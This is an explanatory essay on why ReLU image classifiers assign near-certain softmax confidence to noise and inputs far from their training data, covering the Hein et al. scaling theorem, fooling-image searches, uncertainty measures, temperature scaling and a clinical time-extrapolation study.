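# High-confidence predictions on garbage inputs far from the training data in ReLU networks, and whether invariance or uncertainty prevents them

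## What a garbage input is, and what a classifier's confidence means

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animals and objects. The highest of these probabilities is its confidence. The classifier is usually a neural network trained on pictures that people have labelled. On new pictures of the same sort, its confidence is mostly high and its label mostly right. But its confidence can be just as high on a picture that belongs to no class on the list. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a search program to generate images for a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. One of these images looks like white-noise static to a person, but the network labelled it a lion with more than 99% confidence.

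Static of this kind is a garbage input. It resembles no training example and belongs to no class, yet it receives a high-confidence label. Nguyen and colleagues call it a "fooling image", and others call it a "distal adversarial example". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) prefer "rubbish class example" and say that a classifier should respond with a nearly uniform distribution, which for ten digits means about 10% each. Nguyen and colleagues warn that someone might present white noise instead of a face to a security camera that identifies faces, and bystanders might not recognise this as an attack.

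### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has pictures of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each becomes a vector $x$ of 784 numbers. A small colour picture from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as frogs, ships and airplanes, becomes a vector of 3,072. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets. In a ReLU network the hidden layers then replace every negative result with zero, which is the operation $\max(0, z)$. The last layer leaves out this step and outputs one raw score per class, the logit. Logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

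$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The confidence of the classifier on $x$ is the largest of these $K$ probabilities.

Only the differences between logits matter here, and the exponential magnifies them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiply the same logits by five and the top class gets 99.3%. Among ten classes, a lead of 6.8 over nine tied rivals is enough for 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this fast growth for much of the overconfidence they saw. Their digit classifier gave Gaussian noise, a random value drawn independently for every pixel, a mean confidence of 91%. (Its hidden units were GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the effect is not peculiar to exact ReLUs.)

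Softmax probabilities also sum to one whatever the input, and no output stands for "none of these". A classifier of this type can register doubt only by spreading its probability over the classes, which takes nearly equal logits. Nothing in ordinary training pushes the logits towards equality on static, as the training objective makes plain. For training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the cross-entropy loss is

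$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

A picture whose correct class gets 99% adds 0.01 to the sum, and one whose correct class gets 1% adds 4.6. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce this sum, which includes only training pictures. Two networks with identical outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training digits therefore have identical losses, even if on static one gives every digit 10% and the other gives "5" 99.99%. Which network training produces depends on the functions the architecture can represent and the path the optimiser takes. What a network learns from the labels does carry over to pictures near the training data, which is why classifiers work on new digits. But such pictures are a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{1888}$ possible 8-bit grey pictures of this size, almost all of which look like static.

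Nguyen and colleagues frame this as a difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given a picture. It divides the whole input space among the classes, and the region it labels "lion" may be vastly larger than the part that lions occupy. A generative model learns the joint probability $p(y, x)$, which also yields $p(x)$, a measure of how plausible the picture is. One could then discount a confident label when $p(x)$ is low. In 2014 generative models did not scale to large photographs, so nobody could test the idea on such images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites reports of generative models that gave high density to inputs from outside the class they were supposed to model,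 so an estimate of $p(x)$ can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two failures under one name

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, use "adversarial example" for either of two things:

- an input that lies far from the training data and that the model still classifies with high probability;
- an input $x + \eta$, where the model classifies $x$ with high probability, $\eta$ is a small perturbation, and the model gives $x + \eta$ a different class, again with high probability.

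"High" means above $1 - \epsilon$, with a suggested $\epsilon$ of 0.1, so above 90%. The perturbation may or may not be visible. Garbage inputs are the ones far from the training data. The others are small-perturbation adversarial examples, which still look like members of their true class. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and a strong network of the time gave the photograph a different label.

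Fixing one of these failures does not necessarily fix the other. If a classifier's output is constant within a small ball around every real digit, small perturbations no longer flip the label, but static lies outside all the balls and may still get a confidence of 99.99%. If a classifier instead returns 10% per class beyond some distance from the training pictures, it no longer makes confident predictions on garbage inputs, but within that distance the boundary between "4" and "9" may still run very close to a real 4. Goodfellow and colleagues trace both failures to the nearly linear response of networks to their input, so one method might fix both, but showing that it does would require measuring each failure separately.

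### A fair coin and an unknown object

Low confidence can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a 50% probability, and watching more tosses will not improve that prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. Someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin only four times is also uncertain about its bias, and a thousand tosses would remove most of that uncertainty. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, similarly describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a model's parameters, which one can hope to reduce by collecting more data.

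*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) applies the distinction to a digit classifier. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. Softmax can represent this, because if half the labels for such strokes are "1" and half are "7", the cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives each digit a probability of 50%. A picture of a shoe is a case of epistemic uncertainty, because the training set contains no information about shoes. The loss also has no term for the picture, so minimizing it doesn't require low confidence there.

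One fixed set of trained weights, which makes a deterministic network, gives no direct reading of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) replaces the fixed set with a distribution. Its builder starts from a prior distribution over the weights $\omega$, conditions it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and averages the predictions over the result:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega$$

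Nobody can solve this integral exactly for deep networks, so people draw several weight settings from the distribution, or from an approximation to it, and average the resulting networks' predictions. They hope that the networks all fit the training digits but give different predictions for an image of a shoe.

The usual measure of how far they part is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It uses the entropy $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one:

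$$I = H\big[\text{mean prediction}\big] - \text{mean of } H\big[\text{prediction}\big]$$

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, interpret it as the information about the weights that one would gain by learning the true label of $x$. If the data have already settled the answer at $x$, learning the label adds little information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls the formula popular and credits it to work going back to MacKay in 1992.

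The smallest useful example has two networks and two classes, with entropy in bits.

| Network A | Network B | Mean prediction | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the two networks give 99% to opposite classes, each is nearly certain, but their average is 50%, and almost the whole bit of uncertainty comes from their disagreement. When both return 50%, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, as it should be for a fair coin. The mutual information is also zero when both give 99% to the same class. Because it can never exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, mutual information cannot flag static that every sampled network confidently labels a lion.

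*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) also objects that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. For someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every possible bias equally likely, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. For someone who is sure that the coin has two identical faces but doesn't know which, it is 1 bit, the maximum, although this person arguably knows more. The objection is perhaps less serious for garbage inputs, because conflict between networks is what should lower the average confidence.

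### Invariance and coverage

A model is invariant to a transformation $T$ if applying $T$ to the input doesn't change the output, so that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every $x$. For example, a 4 that moves two pixels to the left is still a 4, and a builder can put this knowledge into the architecture instead of relying on the model to learn it. Training on one picture then has the same effect as training on all its shifted copies. The right transformations depend on the data. Gal and Smith define them as those that leave the probabilities of the labels unchanged, $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid T(x))$, which rules out a half-turn for digits because it turns a 6 into a 9. They concede that the set is very difficult to write down for real photographs.

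Gal and Smith care about invariance because of its effect on coverage, the share of valid inputs that a model classifies confidently instead of rejecting. A program that accepts only exact copies of its training pictures never commits either of the errors in their definition, but it is useless. Anyone who claims to have prevented confident predictions on garbage inputs therefore needs to report coverage too. Ideally, a model would classify every valid input confidently and reject all others. Built-in invariance raises the coverage possible from a finite training set, because every valid picture that an allowed transformation can produce from a training picture counts as familiar. Gal and Smith also argue that a model with no errors on unambiguous data must give $x$ and $T(x)$ the same label, so good test results are indirect evidence of invariance. This argument applies only to inputs the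 data distribution can produce, which excludes static.

### What counts as far, and how to score a detector

Different authors mean different things by "far from the data", and a result about one meaning does not automatically hold for another. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow without limit, so their theorem on near-certain predictions far from the data needs an unbounded input space. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are confined to the box $[0,1]^d$, and with 784 pixels, no two points in the box are more than a Euclidean distance of 28 apart. If an image of a digit already has a pixel at 1, multiplying it by any factor above 1 takes it outside the box. Pearce and colleagues therefore use "far" for unfamiliar kinds of images with valid pixel values, and note that this differs from Hein's usage. Gal and Smith measure distance relative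 to the lengthscale of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions to which certain BNNs converge as they grow wider. The lengthscale sets how quickly the function values at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart.

To test whether low confidence can flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, experimenters mix valid test inputs with OOD inputs, which come from another source and may lie near the training data or far from it. The two standard scores are AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random valid input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to get the higher confidence. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of valid inputs pass. If that threshold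 is 0.90 and 300 of 1,000 noise images exceed it, FPR@95 is 30%.

Both scores depend only on how inputs are ranked, so they can be high even when a classifier is very confident on garbage. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence, yet the AUROC was 90% because most real digits received even higher confidence. A well-chosen threshold would catch much of this noise, but a user who read 91% as the chance of a correct label would be badly wrong. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs from 75% to 99% for plain softmax confidence across common image collections, and typical gains of only 1% to 5% from methods designed to capture uncertainty. Those figures are for ordinary unfamiliar pictures, not images optimised to raise the confidence.

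Invariance and uncertainty are the two proposed ways to prevent high-confidence predictions on garbage inputs, and Gal and Smith require both in their proof that an idealised model has no adversarial examples. Invariance is meant to let a finite training set represent every valid input, so that the model's predictions on valid inputs are not guesses. Uncertainty, whether about the weights or the distance to the nearest data, is meant to lower confidence on all other inputs.

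## Scaling an image until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues proved that if all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by the same factor $\alpha$, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence in one class approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows. This holds for almost any starting image, whether a digit or static, regardless of what the network learned in training. The proof uses the facts that a ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions of input space and that a ray from the origin eventually stays in one of these regions.

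### One affine map per region

An affine function multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, $Vx + a$. For any single input, the operation $\max(0, z)$ only decides which hidden units keep their value and which become zero. A very small network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits shows what follows from this:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)$$

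$$f_1 = 0.5\,h_1 + h_2 - 3, \qquad f_2 = 0.25\,h_1 - 1$$

At the input $(3, 3)$, the first hidden unit is active, with a value of 2, and the second is off. For all inputs with this pattern, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 4$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $f_1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 5$ and $f_2 = 0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 - 2$. These formulas no longer contain a maximum, so both logits are affine in the input.

The same substitution works at any size. Let $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ be the weights and offsets of layer $l$. For a given input $x$, let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of that layer and a 0 for every other unit. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{(l)}$ then has the same effect as applying $\max(0, z)$, so a network with two hidden layers computes

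$$f(x) = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}\Big(W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}\big(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}\big) + b^{(2)}\Big) + b^{(3)}$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $f(x) = Vx + a$ with

$$V = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}W^{(1)}, \qquad a = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}b^{(1)} + W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}b^{(2)} + b^{(3)}$$

Each further hidden layer adds one more $W$ and one more $\Sigma$ to the products.

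$V$ and $a$ depend on $x$ only through the pattern of zeros and ones, so all inputs with the same pattern share one affine map. These inputs form a linear region. Within a region, the value $z$ that enters each hidden unit is also affine in $x$, so the inputs that keep this unit on (or off) lie on one side of a hyperplane. Each region of a network with $N$ hidden units is therefore an intersection of $N$ half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The number of regions is finite because there are at most $2^N$ patterns.

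### Why the confidence tends to one

The points $\alpha x$ with $\alpha \geq 0$ form a ray from the origin through $x$. Each region is convex, so the ray crosses it in at most one interval of $\alpha$. Finitely many of these intervals cover the whole ray, so one of them has no upper end. The network therefore uses the same $V$ and $a$ at every point of the ray beyond some value of $\alpha$.

Write $v_k$ for row $k$ of this $V$. The logit of class $k$ is now $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the steepest slope. Its lead over another class $r$ is

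$$f_{k^*}(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_{k^*} - v_r,\, x\rangle + a_{k^*} - a_r$$

The factor after $\alpha$ is positive, so the lead grows without limit and the offsets stop mattering. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}}$ finishes the proof:

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k^*} e^{-\left(f_{k^*}(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x)\right)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

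The argument needs a single steepest slope, which the theorem secures with two conditions. First, no region's $V$ may contain two identical rows, because the outputs of two classes with identical rows could grow at the same rate however far the image is scaled. Second, the result holds only for almost every $x$, because two different rows can still tie along some directions. Those directions lie in the hyperplane $\langle v_k - v_m, x\rangle = 0$, which has zero volume, so a randomly drawn noise image lies on it with probability zero.

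The condition on the rows can fail. In the small network above, both hidden units are off at $(-1, 1)$ and at every larger multiple of that point. $V$ is then zero, so the logits stay at $-3$ and $-1$, and the second class keeps a probability of 88% however far the input is scaled. Hein and colleagues consider such a failure hardly imaginable for a normally trained network, unless its output is constant. The theorem would not apply to a network with identical rows in all its unbounded regions, but they leave open how to train one.

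The proof gives no bound on how far the image must be scaled, so the factor could be two or a million. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that when a network is trained by gradient descent, its output along any direction from the origin approaches a straight line, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. In experiments the output was often almost straight close to the training data, with linear fits reaching an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line. A finite number of regions doesn't imply that the output straightens so early, because the last boundary on a ray could be very far out. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also warn against merging the two results, since the rate describes what gradient descent converges to in an idealised account of training, the neural tangent kernel, while the regions describe what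 the architecture can represent at all.

Linear growth in the network's output produces certainty only because a softmax converts that output into probabilities. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to an intervention, uses the same lemma about rays to get the opposite result. It evaluates a probability density at the network's output. As the output moves away along a line, the density falls to zero and the model's estimate of the evidence shrinks.

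### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Suppose the input to the small network is $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Below $\alpha = 1$ only the second hidden unit is active, between 1 and 2 neither is, and above 2 only the first is. The input stays in this last region as $\alpha$ grows. There the first logit exceeds the second by $0.5\alpha - 3$, so the probability of class 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-(0.5\alpha - 3)})$.

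People often correct overconfident classifiers with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ above 1. They choose $T$ once, using held-out valid data. The table compares the small network's confidence without scaling and with $T = 5$.

| $\alpha$ | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 88% (class 2) | 60% (class 2) |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
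| 10 | 2 | 88% (class 1) | 60% (class 1) |
| 20 | 7 | 99.9% (class 1) | 80% (class 1) |
| 75 | 34.5 | above 99.9999% (class 1) | 99.9% (class 1) |

Along the ray, the network first predicts class 2, then gives the classes equal probability at $\alpha = 6$, and only after that becomes certain of class 1, so its confidence doesn't rise steadily. Someone who tested it only at $\alpha = 6$ would find the uncertainty they wanted.

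Confidence reaches 99.9% when the logit gap divided by $T$ is 6.9, which happens at $\alpha \approx 6 + 13.8\,T$. A temperature of 5 moves this point from about 20 to about 75, and a temperature of 100 moves it to about 1,390, but no fixed $T$ removes it. With two classes, dividing by $T$ also doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so AUROC and FPR@95 stay the same. To keep confidence low along the whole ray, $T$ would have to grow with $\alpha$, which would require measuring the distance.

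Rejecting all inputs below a confidence threshold also fails, because an input scaled far enough passes any threshold short of 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the softmax scores can prevent this overconfidence and that the architecture has to change. Radial basis function networks, for example, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data.

### Scaled noise in trained networks

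Hein and colleagues also measured how large $\alpha$ must be in practice. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, on the colour image datasets SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes). They trained all the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, they searched for the smallest $\alpha \geq 1$ at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%.

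They always found such a factor. The table gives the median $\alpha$ for normally trained networks and a second measurement on images that they had clipped back to valid pixel values. The third column gives the calculated share of noise values that exceed 1 after multiplication by the median $\alpha$, assuming the original values are uniform between 0 and 1.

| Training set | Median $\alpha$ for 99.9% confidence | Values above 1 at this $\alpha$ | Clipped images with over 95% confidence |
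|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

These factors correspond to very different distances. A uniform noise image with $d$ values lies about $\sqrt{d/3}$ from the origin, which is 16 for MNIST and 32 for the colour images. The median MNIST noise image therefore reaches 99.9% confidence at a distance of about 24. An all-white MNIST image is farther out, at 28, so the scaled noise leaves the valid range only because a third of its pixels are too bright. For SVHN the distance is about 900, roughly sixteen times that of an all-white image. The theorem predicts certainty in both cases but does not explain this difference. Even networks that Hein and colleagues trained to be unsure on noise reached 99.9% at some $\alpha$.

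Scaling pushes pixels out of the valid range, so Hein and colleagues repeated the test with clipping, which sets every value above 1 back to 1. On MNIST at the median $\alpha$, scaling and clipping turn a third of the pixels fully white and make the others 50% brighter. On the colour datasets, they produce a nearly white picture with scattered darker or coloured specks. At least 98.7% of these valid images still got more than 95% confidence.

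The theorem doesn't explain that second result, because clipping stops the image from following a straight ray to infinity. As $\alpha$ grows, each pixel of the clipped image rises to 1 and stays there, so every noise image without an exactly black value ends up all white. The box of valid images contains no region that extends to infinity, and the logits inside it are bounded, so the confidence has a maximum below 100%. A ReLU network could in principle give ten classes 10% each on all the static in the box. That these four networks didn't do so is an empirical finding. On the colour sets, it may also reveal more about how they label almost white images than about how they label static, since the clipped images are so similar.

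### Which layers and activations the theorem covers

The proof only requires the classifier to be piecewise affine. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are linear, so the proof still holds for networks that use them. Max pooling selects the largest of several values, which can be expressed with one more matrix of zeros and ones. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so that slope replaces the zeros in $\Sigma$ and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover networks with layers that normalise activations by their own size, because those layers are not piecewise affine.

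Many current networks use smooth activations instead of ReLUs, and Rocha and colleagues caution that the result does not automatically extend to them. The GELU, which is standard in transformers, approaches a straight line for large positive inputs and zero for large negative ones. A GELU network can still grow in both directions. Rocha and colleagues trained one with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output had a slope of 5.5 on the right and −5.9 on the left. The 34 hidden units with positive input weights produced the growth on the right, and the 30 with negative weights produced it on the left. In a series of 15 networks of different widths, 14 grew in both directions. The exception had only positive input weights after training.

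These networks had one input and one numerical output, so the experiment didn't measure confidence. But softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. If those gaps keep growing along a line, confidence tends to 1, as it does for ReLU networks. Most GELU classifiers probably share the problem, though nobody has proved it in the way Hein and colleagues did for piecewise-affine classifiers.

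Sigmoid units behave differently because their output always lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to $x^2$ levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. In a classifier with such units the logits are bounded, so the confidence can't approach 100% as it does in the theorem. It can still be very high, since with two classes a logit difference of 6.9 gives 99.9% confidence.

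*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* tests tanh, cosine and quadratic units, which extrapolate well mainly when the function to be learned resembles the activation. Similarly, Rocha and colleagues point out that ReLU networks can continue $|x|$ almost without error, because $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces and the training interval includes both. For static there is no true function to continue, so only the size of the logits matters. Cosine units keep the logits bounded but let them rise and fall along the ray without settling. In a network with one hidden layer, quadratic units make the logits grow with $\alpha^2$, so the network becomes certain sooner than it would with ReLUs.

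Some evidence seems to point the other way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions became less confident as inputs became less familiar. The predictions moved towards the best constant prediction, which minimises the training loss if the network must ignore its input. For ten equally common classes, this is 10% each. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, rotated and noisy pictures produced smaller activations in the later layers than ordinary pictures, so the fixed offsets determined most of the output. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

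The two findings are compatible because scaling changes the input in a different way. Kang and colleagues develop their theory for ReLU networks without offsets and assume that every input has a length of at most 1. For such a network, $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ holds exactly. Doubling the pixel values therefore doubles every logit, and confidence rises as soon as scaling begins, not only after the input reaches a final region. Confidence on a strange input thus depends on how the input differs from the training data. Rotation and moderate noise tend to shrink the activations inside the network, whereas scaling enlarges them.

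Rocha and colleagues also restrict their claim of unlimited divergence to regression networks without normalisation, partly because a softmax output cannot diverge. This is correct, but it does not prevent overconfidence, because a softmax probability can still come arbitrarily close to 1 as the logits grow without limit.

### When the scaled input is time

The theorem may matter little in practice for images, since nobody shows a classifier a picture whose pixels are 28 times too bright, but many other inputs have no upper limit. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) are concerned with hospital data, where patients and protocols change after the training period. They prove that increasing a single feature is enough to move the input into a region it never leaves. If the region's $V$ has no zero entries, every logit then goes to plus or minus infinity, and the prediction's uncertainty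 approaches a fixed level. In their plots of synthetic data, changing the input affects the uncertainty less and less farther from the training points, except along the decision boundaries.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, apply this to time. Their networks receive a summary of a brain scan together with the date, and they predict whether the person is cognitively normal, mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease. The scan stays within its usual range, but the date keeps increasing. The proof needs one extra step, which is to add the scan's constant contribution in the first layer to the offsets. This leaves a ReLU network whose only input is time, so the theorem applies. The condition on the rows must then hold for the column of $V$ that belongs to time, because a network that doesn't depend on the date doesn't become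 more certain as years pass.

The network eventually predicts the class whose logit rises fastest with time. For large enough dates, whether a hidden unit is on depends on whether its input rises or falls with time. If every unit's input does one or the other, the same units end up on for all scans, and the network becomes certain of the same diagnosis for every patient.

Hoffmann and Klein first tested this on synthetic scans with ten levels of severity. They trained on data from April 2019 to June 2020 and predicted up to about four and a half years beyond that period on either side. Accuracy fell from 78% inside the period to 14% outside it. They also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. Outside the training period it was 0.64 for a deterministic network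 that adapts its last layer to the patient's earlier records. In their plotted example, this network puts nearly all its probability on one severity level at times far from the records.

The real data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of patients and healthy volunteers. The training set has 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008. Two later test sets contain only participants from that first phase, with 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025. A plain ReLU network that ignores a patient's history had a calibration error of 0.10 inside the training period, 0.52 on the first later set and 0.55 on the second. The participants were at least eight years older in the later sets, which also changes how their scans look, so the test does not isolate the effect of the date.

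Hoffmann and Klein write that the limit is already reached a few years beyond the known records, on both synthetic and real data, but their averages for real patients show serious miscalibration rather than near-certainty. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The plain network's macro-F1 score, a measure of correct classification averaged over the three diagnoses, was about 6% on both later sets, which is possible only if at most one prediction in ten was right. Its average confidence was therefore at most about 65%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for the synthetic data. Some individual predictions may well have been close to 100%, but the typical prediction had moved only part of the way to the limit.

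Adapting the last layer to the patient's history, with fixed weights, reduced the error to 0.22 and 0.28 on the two later sets. Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain and averaging over them reduced it further, to 0.18 on both. For the plain network, averaging over the last layer alone gave errors of 0.38 and 0.34. In the simulation, it lowered the error from 0.64 to 0.39. Hoffmann and Klein used a small share of data from outside the training period to set the width of the prior for this averaging. A hospital would not have such data when it makes its first long-range prediction.

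## Unrecognisable images inside the valid pixel range, with and without a search

The theorem about certainty far from the data doesn't apply to images with valid pixel values, so a trained network could in principle be unsure about all static. One way to check is to record the network's confidence on random noise. Another is to search, which means repeatedly changing an image to raise the confidence. Searches have found unrecognisable images that several kinds of model classify with high confidence. Results for random and merely unfamiliar images are more mixed, and confidence falls on many of them.

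### Evolving an image

Nguyen and colleagues searched with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its weights. For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picks one of these images at random, alters it and runs the network on the result. If the altered image gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's current image, it replaces that image.

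Nguyen and colleagues stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding has one number for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel. The search starts from uniform noise and mutates the numbers independently, so the results look like static. The indirect encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One change to a CPPN alters many pixels at once, which produces symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used CPPNs to breed pictures that both people and an ImageNet classifier could recognise, and the researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures too.

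They attacked two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet is a small convolutional network with ReLU units that classifies MNIST digits with a test error of 0.94%. AlexNet was trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and has an error of 42.6%. It also uses ReLUs, but some of its layers normalise their activations, so it is not exactly piecewise affine.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
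|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took under 50 generations to produce static that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence, for all ten digits. On ImageNet, the same encoding reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the thousand classes. The CPPN images did far better on ImageNet, with a median confidence of 88%. That is about what AlexNet gives to real photographs it classifies correctly (86.7%), and well above its median for all validation photographs (60.3%).

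Some of the CPPN images contain recognisable features of the class the network assigns them. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water. People would not name these objects unprompted, but many can see the connection once they know the label. Many images also repeat one motif, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the confidence often dropped a little. They concluded that the network responds more to local features than to an object's overall structure, since a real object would not have so many copies of the same part.

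Confidence stayed low for the many breeds of dogs and cats. One possible reason is that AlexNet was trained on more pictures of these animals and so overfitted them less. Another is that a pattern which raises the logit for one breed of spaniel also raises it for other spaniels, so the softmax divides the probability between them. In that case, the combined probability for all dog breeds may be as high as the confidence for other classes.

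Someone with access to the weights can search much faster. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class's probability with respect to the pixels. This produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Penalising extreme pixel values made the images easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With more blurring at each step, many classes never reached 99%.

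### Other networks, and an extra class for fooling images

To test whether fooling images depend on quirks of one particular network, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and tested them on a second that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same label to 64% of the ImageNet images and 46% of the MNIST images. Both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence for 6% of the ImageNet images and 27% of the MNIST images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network with a different architecture, agreement on the label fell to about 20%, which is still far above chance with a thousand classes. So the images' effect depends partly on features that many networks learn and partly on details of the network used in the search.

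They also evolved images to raise the average confidence of three ImageNet networks with different architectures. After 4,000 generations, the average confidence was at least 90% for 231 classes, and the median over all classes was 65%. An average of 90% requires each network to give the class at least 70%, so there was little disagreement on those images to serve as a warning.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent fooling by training networks on fooling images. They added 6,000 of these images to the MNIST training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network and repeated the search. They continued until they had 15 networks, adding 1,000 new fooling images each time. The median confidence of the new fooling images fluctuated between 72.5% and 99.97% without any lasting decline, and was 99.15% for the last network. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.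 The error on real digits stayed near 1%, so each network had learned the eleventh class without getting worse at the other ten, but the search still found fooling images outside that class.

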